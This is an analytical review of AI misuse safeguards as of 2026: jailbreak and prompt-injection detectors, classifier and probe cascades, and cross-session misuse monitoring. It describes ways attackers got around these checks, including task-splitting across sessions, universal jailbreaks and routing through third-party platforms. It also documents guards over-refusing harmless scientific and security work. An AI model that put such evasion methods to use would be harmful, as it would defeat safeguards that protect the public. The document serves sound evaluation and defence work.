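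Many of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests were ordinary requests phrased as jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues count a flag on such a prompt as a false alarm because answering the request would do no harm. That is reasonable if the flag blocks the prompt. But if the system only logs the flag, some of these false alarms would be useful, since an operator might want to know that somebody is testing jailbreaks on harmless questions.

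Among general models, newer and larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and the two caught nearly the same share of jailbreaks.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector can do well on this measure and still catch very few attacks at a false-positive rate that users would tolerate.

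Suppose a detector scores 950 of 1,000 harmless prompts below 0.3 and the other 50 above 0.9, because those 50 contain words typical of attacks. It scores every attack 0.8. An attack outranks a harmless prompt 95% of the time, which gives a high ROC-AUC of 0.95. But if the operator can accept only ten false alarms, the threshold has to be above 0.9, and the detector catches no attacks.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found a milder case of this in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on unfamiliar data, including a set that combined 339 injections with NotInject's 339 harmless sentences. A simple detector based on word frequencies had a ROC-AUC of 0.92.

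| False-positive rate allowed | Harmless sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3 of 339 | 23% |
| 5% | 17 of 339 | 54% |
| 10% | 34 of 339 | 75% |

Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration, though they did not test this directly. Poor calibration can explain why a threshold chosen on one dataset works badly on another, but not the figures in the table, because standard recalibration changes the scores without changing their order. In the invented example, the 50 harmless prompts would still rank above every attack after it. The detector would have to be trained to tell those prompts from attacks, as Li and Liu tried to do with InjecGuard.

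No detector was best on every dataset. LLM Guard, which ran ProtectAI's classifier, caught almost none of the attacks in the NotInject set at a 5% false-positive rate. On a larger set of more conventional injections, it caught 33% at the same rate, more than any of Akinrele and Gowda's own detectors. None of their detectors caught more than 12% of the attacks in the larger set at a 1% false-positive rate.

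These detectors were trained on only 694 prompts, so they are probably weaker than commercial ones. Their evaluation method is still the right one for an operator to copy. The operator would first choose an acceptable false alarm rate, then measure recall at that rate. The harmless test prompts should resemble those of the operator's own users.

### Certified limits on missed attacks

A test result describes past prompts, while an operator wants to know about future ones. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, provide a statistical guarantee for general models that act as guards. Many of these models return only "block" or "allow", which leaves no threshold to adjust, so the researchers adjust the model's instructions instead:

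1. Software uses training examples to write 20 versions of the instructions.
2. The model applies each version to a separate set of labelled attacks, and the software counts how many it misses.
3. From this count, the software calculates an upper limit on the version's true miss rate. The calculation is stricter than it would be for one version, because any of the 20 could do well by luck.
4. The software rejects every version whose limit is above the operator's target. From the rest, it chooses the one that allows the most harmless prompts.

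If a version misses none of m test attacks, it passes when:

(1 − target miss rate)^m ≤ accepted chance of error ÷ number of versions

Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and the operator accepts a 10% chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 20 versions, the right-hand side is 0.005. A version that missed 10% of attacks would catch 51 in a row with a probability of 0.9^51, or 0.0046, so 51 attacks without a miss are enough. For a target of 1%, the operator would need 528.

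The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks. A new kind of attack, a different group of users or an update to the model can break this assumption. The guarantee also does not cover attackers who adapt to the guard, and determined testers have got past most published detectors.

There is also no certified limit on false alarms. Jawad and colleagues developed a second method that uses the test results to keep rewriting the instructions. It found an acceptable version in all 12 of their prompt-injection settings, while the first method failed in four. With GPT-5.4-mini as the guard, the second method gave these results on documents that might contain injections:

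| Target for missed attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless documents blocked |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |

The guard met every target, but at the strictest one it blocked more than a fifth of harmless documents. On an easier dataset, it blocked only 6% of harmless prompts at the same target.

The same arithmetic could also bound a guard's false-positive rate. If a guard with fixed instructions flagged none of 2,302 harmless prompts, the operator could be 90% confident that its false-positive rate was below 0.1%, under the same assumption about future prompts. Harmless prompts are much easier to collect than attacks. Jawad and colleagues list controlling both kinds of error together as an open problem.

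### Who gets the false alarms

An overall false-positive rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is much higher. Suppose biologists write 1% of harmless prompts, and a guard wrongly flags 20% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.3%, the same as GPT-5.2's in BELLS-O. A random sample of 300 harmless prompts would include about three from biologists.

None of these studies measured errors by profession, so the evidence about particular groups is mostly indirect. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their average may hide unequal rates between groups of users, and Li and Liu warn that NotInject may understate the problem in fields such as healthcare and finance.

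The concern about blocking harmless prompts is strongest for security researchers, whose work involves quoting and discussing attacks. NotInject shows that attack vocabulary alone can make a detector flag a harmless prompt. When Akinrele and Gowda looked separately at harmless prompts full of such words, even the leading type of detector did little better than chance. They also designed a rule-based score that makes an allowance for defensive or educational prompts, but not if the prompt mentions something like malware, as security researchers' prompts often do.

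The tests don't show how often guard models block biologists' harmless questions. Qwen3Guard caught all 100 BELLS-O prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the harmless prompts were everyday requests, so a guard that flagged every mention of a dangerous pathogen could have done just as well. A fairer test would include questions from vaccine researchers and hospital laboratories.

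A guard could apply its policy perfectly and still block an answer a doctor needs. Under the medical rule reproduced in *CourtGuard*, a plain recommendation is a violation unless it comes with a statement of uncertainty or advice to consult a healthcare professional, even though a doctor who asks about a treatment is already one.

Speakers of less common languages risk having harmless prompts blocked because classifiers are trained on fewer examples of their languages. OpenAI, for example, trained a moderation classifier mostly on English. Tests in these languages are also harder to build. Waibl and colleagues used a language model to translate 720 prompts into less common languages, and 74 translations still failed their quality check after five attempts. Even with a multilingual guard such as Qwen3Guard, an operator would need a false-positive rate for each language to know whether the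 guard works equally well in all of them.

### Verified access and appeals

A provider can reduce false alarms for professionals by verifying who they are. It might check a security researcher's identity and employer, then set a higher threshold for flagging that account's cybersecurity questions, because harmful questions are rarer among verified researchers. Suppose one malware question in 100 from the general public is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 from verified researchers. If a flag multiplies the odds of harm by ten, a flagged question has a 9% chance of being harmful in the first group and a 0.1% chance in the second.

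Verified access should cover only the subject the person works on, since a job in network security is no reason to relax checks on questions about pathogens. The provider still needs to monitor verified accounts, because anyone who steals one gets its privileges. Students, independent researchers and people whose employers the provider doesn't recognise may be unable to qualify. Users who qualify have to give up some privacy, which may be a serious drawback for someone investigating a government's spyware.

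Operators can also adapt the policy to their users without checking each person separately. A hospital that already controls who can log in could give a policy-reading guard a policy that allows frank discussion of overdoses and drug interactions. This would help a doctor using the hospital's system, but not one using a public chatbot at home.

Appeals can restore an account after a mistake, but they are little help to a doctor who needs an answer during a consultation, and users who never learn that a guard interfered won't know to appeal. Successful appeals would give the provider real examples of harmless prompts that look dangerous, which Li and Liu had to ask GPT-4o-mini to invent. These examples would come only from users who appealed, so the provider would still have to look for false alarms among those who didn't.

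## Checking every exchange as the answer is written, 2025 to 2026

The BELLS-O comparison found that harmful answers can be easier to recognise than harmful prompts, which suggests that checking answers is the better method. But a chatbot displays its answer while the model is still writing it, so a guard that checks only finished answers acts after the user has seen them, unless the company makes every user wait. Live checking needs a classifier that can judge an unfinished answer, and it has to use little compute because it runs on every exchange.

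Anthropic published such a system in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on nearly every question in a subject. They concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person would need accurate answers to many questions to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works once or twice is much less dangerous than one that works nearly every time.

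### From written rules to training data

The constitution in the name is a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and they permit lists of common medicines and explanations of school chemistry. Anthropic turned the rules into classifiers as follows:

1. A model with no training in refusing requests writes questions on the topics in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
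2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, while another model invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic adds harmless material collected from contractors and fine-tunes one model to judge prompts and another to judge answers.

Unlike OpenAI's 2022 method, Anthropic's uses no customer prompts. Staff can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples.

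After every token, the answer classifier produces a score estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the score exceeds a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many ordinary requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests on chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The two best-known results, the 3,000 hours of failed attacks and the small increase in refusals, therefore come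 from different systems.

An extra 0.38 points means 3,800 more refusals in every million exchanges, nearly all of them probably harmless.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Judging prompts and answers separately proved insufficient because the two can look harmless alone but be harmful together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces it, always taking the prompt into account. The existing prompt classifier could be used this way without special training.

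The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues next tried a cascade, in which a classifier about a third of the size read everything and passed roughly 10% of traffic to the full-sized one. A false alarm from the small classifier led only to a second check.

If the full-sized classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage of the cascade uses about 0.33 and the second about 0.10. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's total, so any large further reduction had to come from there.

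### A probe inside the model

A linear probe does away with the separate first-stage model. While a language model processes a token, it produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = (weights × activations) + constant

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The value z is called a logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 means 88%, and a logit of −4 means 1.8%.

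The probe uses activations the main model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

One alarming word can produce a high logit in a harmless answer, so during training the software averages the logits of the last 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 12. That one token alone would make harm look certain, but the average is −2.06, which corresponds to an 11% probability of harm. Much shorter and much longer windows both gave worse results. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, because that requires storing only one number.

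The training labels cause a different problem. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, after which only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a softmax-weighted loss:

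loss = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ ÷ τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at token t, σ converts it to a probability, and y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The sum in the second line runs over all the scored tokens, so the weights add up to 1. A smaller τ puts more of the weight on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

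Take an exchange with only three scored positions, whose averaged logits are −4, −4 and 3. The third position gets 99.8% of the weight.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The probe receives almost no penalty for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as safe. In a harmless exchange, the penalty for a single confident false alarm is about three times as large as it would be with equal weights. This weighting suits live checking, where one alarm is enough to end the answer.

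Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose material they had kept out of the training data. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly the same rate as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

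The probe and the Haiku classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they stop more attacks than either does alone. Two classifiers that both read the text agreed more closely, and combining them helped less.

### One score, and a million exchanges

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

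final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose armies have studied the novelist's poison as a weapon. The probe's logit is 2 because of the subject, while the classifier's is −4 because the question is for a novel. The final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a probability of 33%. With an illustrative refusal threshold of 50%, the answer would continue. If the user had asked how to produce the poison in quantity and the classifier had given a logit of 3, the final logit would be 2.45 and the probability 92%, so the system would refuse.

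Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, the Haiku classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. More than 99% of the exchanges that got a second check would therefore still have been answered.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

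| System | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The new system clearly saves a great deal of computation, but it reduces refusals by less than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The new system also refused more than the two versions immediately before it, although the four systems ran at different times and did not all protect the same model.

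### What a refusal rate can show

The 0.05% refusal rate presumably includes some harmful exchanges that were correctly refused, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many. The overall false-positive rate is therefore not known exactly, but it cannot be much above 0.05%, because almost all traffic is harmless.

A rate of 500 refusals per million exchanges gives very little information about precision, the share of refused exchanges that were harmful. If ten exchanges in a million were harmful and the system refused all ten, the other 490 refusals would be false alarms, and precision would be 2%. If attackers who kept retrying accounted for 400 of the 500 refusals, precision would be 80%. Somebody would have to read a sample of the refused exchanges to find out which figure is closer.

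As with guard models, scientists could also face a higher refusal rate than the average. If 1% of exchanges concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among them, the system would be refusing 5% of those exchanges. The probe tends to flag harmless scientific requests, so scientists are likely to face more refusals even if the second stage corrects most of the errors.

### How much the attack tests prove

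One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated assuming that vulnerabilities are found independently and at a constant rate.

| System | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
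| Two-stage cascade | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

The interval for the newest system contains the measured rates of all three others. If the newest system were exactly as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, there would still be a 15% chance that it would account for so few of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems.

The evidence for reading prompt and answer together is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the two designs were equally strong, a difference this large in favour of the joint design would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

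Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one attacker may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so the attempts are not independent. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants practice questions with marking schemes. Those changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer systems.

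No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The participants' failure to find one is therefore poor evidence that a skilled and determined group could not.

Some failures occurred outside the classifiers. In the 2025 tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole deployed system.

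All the attack tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well the same design would detect fraud, stalking or cyberattacks. In those areas, the line between harmful and ordinary requests may be harder to describe in a constitution.

### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also runs a cascade, but its first stage detects topics instead of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the first tier as a fast classifier that decided whether content was related to biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current version, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If any of several topic classifiers flags a message, a second model trained to reason about safety places the answer in a written classification of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

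A student's question about how vaccines work will always go to OpenAI's second stage, whereas Anthropic's probe should let it pass. OpenAI's design therefore uses more compute on harmless science. But its first stage is easier to get right, because it only has to detect that a conversation is about biology and doesn't need to recognise a cleverly disguised dangerous request. Only the second stage has to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm.

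OpenAI has since added classifiers that read activations, as Anthropic's probe does. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI introduced them with GPT-5.6 to protect against misuse in cybersecurity. In higher-risk uses, they can pause the text while another check determines whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the text resumes, so a false alarm from the classifiers causes only a short wait. OpenAI has to retrain them for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

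The best outside figures come from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. In its test, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Missed requests therefore fell by about half, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% to 4.7%.

Part of that difference may come from how SecureBio tested the two models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI's biology filters were off during that assessment, so the earlier results may reflect the model's own refusals. The Astra results combine the model's refusals with blocks by the monitor and count evasive answers as refusals.

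At Astra's rates, if one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of refusals would be correct. That share could be higher in ordinary use, because the harmless requests in a biosecurity test are probably closer to the borderline than most harmless requests from users.

### Wrongful blocks in the models of 2026

The drawback of live checks is especially easy to see in Anthropic's newest pair of models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When one of Fable's safeguards triggers, the user often gets a "fallback", an answer from a less capable Claude model.

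Fable 5 appeared in June 2026 with a fallback rate of 5%, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card. The commentary names three triggers: biology, cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI models. The rate is a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate in the shadow deployment, though the two figures measure different things, since the shadow test covered only weapons topics and a fallback still produces an answer. Still, the low rate from January did not carry over to a more capable model with broader restrictions.

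The commentary defends the 5% rate by arguing that Anthropic would not have released the model without safeguards, so users would otherwise have had the weaker model all the time. It still urges Anthropic to lower the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, because most requests are not malicious.

Biology users had the most reason to complain, because at launch Anthropic sent almost all biology queries to the weaker model, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Some users' sessions stopped mid-task, and one user joked that Fable still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Anthropic defended its caution by citing its own tests, in which the model could have significantly helped someone make a biological weapon.

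In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its testing, with the largest benefit for everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. How many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes depends on which questions Anthropic thinks should trigger one. Constantin reports that the safeguards still cover toxicology, so the novelist's question about poison could trigger a mistaken fallback.

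The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June after someone found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks new techniques.

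Users soon complained that Fable had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside benchmark found the model unchanged. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and users had mistaken its work for Fable's. Silently rewriting prompts can cause the same confusion.

When Anthropic released version 5.1 in September, it published scores for Fable and Mythos side by side. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks done through typed commands. According to paddo, the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable's score on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Because the two models are identical apart from their safeguards, the gap is better evidence that safeguards intervene when they shouldn't than any count of complaints.

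The score may understate how often the safeguards intervened, since the weaker fallback model can solve many tasks too. If Mythos would have solved every diverted task and the fallback model solved 70% of them, a loss of 5.1 points would mean the safeguards had diverted 17% of tasks.

Switching models can also weaken security. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An operator who switches to a weaker model as a precaution should therefore test that model's defences too.

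Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless and borderline uses, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cybersecurity skills. The classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI similarly warns in *Path to Astra* that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

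Many of the refusals that security professionals encounter are deliberate. OpenAI tested Astra on writing small programs that demonstrate a software flaw, which defenders use to decide what to repair first and attackers can use to break in. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% for members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. A better classifier would not close that gap, because the policy requires it to block these requests unless OpenAI has verified the user. It also would not stop a user who spreads a harmful project over several sessions or accounts, each containing only permitted requests.

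## Finding misuse spread over many conversations, 2025 to 2026

Some harmful projects contain no single exchange that a classifier should block. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of click farms, which defraud advertisers with fake clicks, as a harm that appears only in aggregate. A user who asks an AI agent to click a button on a web page may be running a click farm or testing the page. No classifier could tell which from the request alone, but fifty thousand clicks on advertisements from one account would be much easier to interpret.

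Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger example. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The system prompt read like that of an ordinary companion app. The studio advertised its service as fully human and charged people to keep chatting, but nothing in an exchange showed either fact.

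Users can also split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) had automated attackers try two forbidden tasks on nine models. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of what the task required. The attackers succeeded 18.7% of the time with a single prompt, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Some models, including GPT-5.4, were hardly more vulnerable to split tasks.

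A provider that stores prompts and answers can search them later for patterns like these.

### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its chatbot without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Software records features of each conversation, such as its length, and a language model adds others, such as its topic.
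2. Software converts the topic descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to dark comedies.

Clio removes identifying details in several steps. The models have instructions to omit private information from their descriptions and summaries. Clio then discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. Finally, another model reads the cluster summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

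Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics. It sorted them by topic with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing, but the test did not measure how much misuse Clio finds. They also audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

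Clio found some misuse. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Because Clio compares meanings, it also grouped some requests that a search for matching text would have missed.

When Anthropic uses Clio to search for misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check for private information, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A rule that hides small groups of users would also hide small groups of criminals. But the reassuring privacy audit does not describe this version of Clio. Anthropic does not ban or restrict accounts automatically on the basis of a cluster alone.

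Clio can also reveal mistakes by real-time classifiers, including false alarms that no user has appealed. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. Where the measures disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also missed many translations of sexually explicit text.

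Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic developed a closer check on individual users for computer use, a feature it launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. Sumers and colleagues call the method hierarchical summarisation:

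1. A model reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites representative interactions.
3. The model assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person reviews the case.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer reads the cited prompts and a random sample of others.

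Suppose a user has 400 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. That is 40 million tokens, more than current models can read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each would total only 120,000 tokens. One summary might mention a click on an advertisement, and the report combining the summaries would show that the account had done little else for a week.

The random sample in the last step matters because the model chooses its own citations. If its interpretation of the user's behavior is wrong, the model may cite the few interactions that support that interpretation.

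Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, about 16 of the 400 summaries in the example would be too inaccurate to rely on. Scattered errors might not change the overall report, but the same error repeated in many summaries could. The 96% doesn't measure how often the method flags the right user. Sumers and colleagues measured the reports' precision and recall against reviewers' judgements, but published no figures.

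The model has a list of harms to look for and instructions to report any others it finds. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, for example, although the list did not specifically cover them. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful activity Anthropic had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### From one account to a network

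After finding one suspicious account, investigators look for others connected to it. The table lists signals from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), with innocent explanations investigators would need to rule out.

| Signal | What investigators found | Possible innocent explanation |
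|---|---|---|
| Payment | Accounts shared payment methods | An employer pays for its staff |
| Timing and wording | Accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times | Students are doing the same assignment |
| Email address | The address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly sent phishing messages | A criminal stole the address |
| Published text | Comments written with ChatGPT appeared on five online platforms | Somebody copied them |

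Anthropic's distillation cases show why these links matter. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. According to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a programmer. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic identified the companies from a combination of network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity.

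An investigation can also begin outside the log. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that an inquiry into AI-written social media posts had led it to a fake institute promoting Russian interests. The operators had prompted ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any sign of their native language. OpenAI's investigators then looked at the institute's website, where 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from other people's work.

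Users sometimes describe the rest of an operation themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have thought the safeguards had prevented the harm. However, users can exaggerate or lie. In the same report, OpenAI says it could not verify scammers' claims about their earnings.

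Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case in May in which a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated further because the application appeared to come from civilian researchers but the work was to take place at a military institute.

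The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the scientists' prompts. But its developers also used Claude through other accounts without that protection, and they referred to the scientists as customers who disliked being blocked.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention and continued the virus research, using Claude to help edit the results. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

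The bans clearly did not keep the operator out, but the investigation uncovered a network that no classifier could have found in the original grant application. The investigation also took much more work than a classifier's decision. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

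### How Magnet scores an account

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested ways to automate this work. One model read the account's whole history, and another judged each session separately. Both lost about half their recall on a dataset whose attacks were visible mainly across sessions. The histories fitted easily into the model's context window, so the problem was finding the relevant messages among the rest. A third version, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, maintained its recall. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each dataset and models from only one company.

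Isak and Dressman object that nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking fragment will matter. Their detector, Magnet, published in August 2026, instead keeps a record of what each account has obtained:

1. Experts divide each known type of attack into the capabilities it requires.
2. A language model reads the AI's answers from each session and marks every capability 1 if the answers provided it and 0 if they did not.
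3. Software combines the account's rows with a logical OR, which gives 1 if any of the rows has a 1.
4. The software flags the account when it has at least k of the n capabilities required for any one attack.

Suppose an attack needs four capabilities, A to D, and the threshold is three.

| Session | A | B | C | D | Total so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
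| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Combined | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Flagged |

No session provides more than two capabilities, but the account reaches the threshold in session 4. The harmless second session doesn't lower the total, and getting A twice doesn't raise it. A reviewer can see which capabilities led to the flag.

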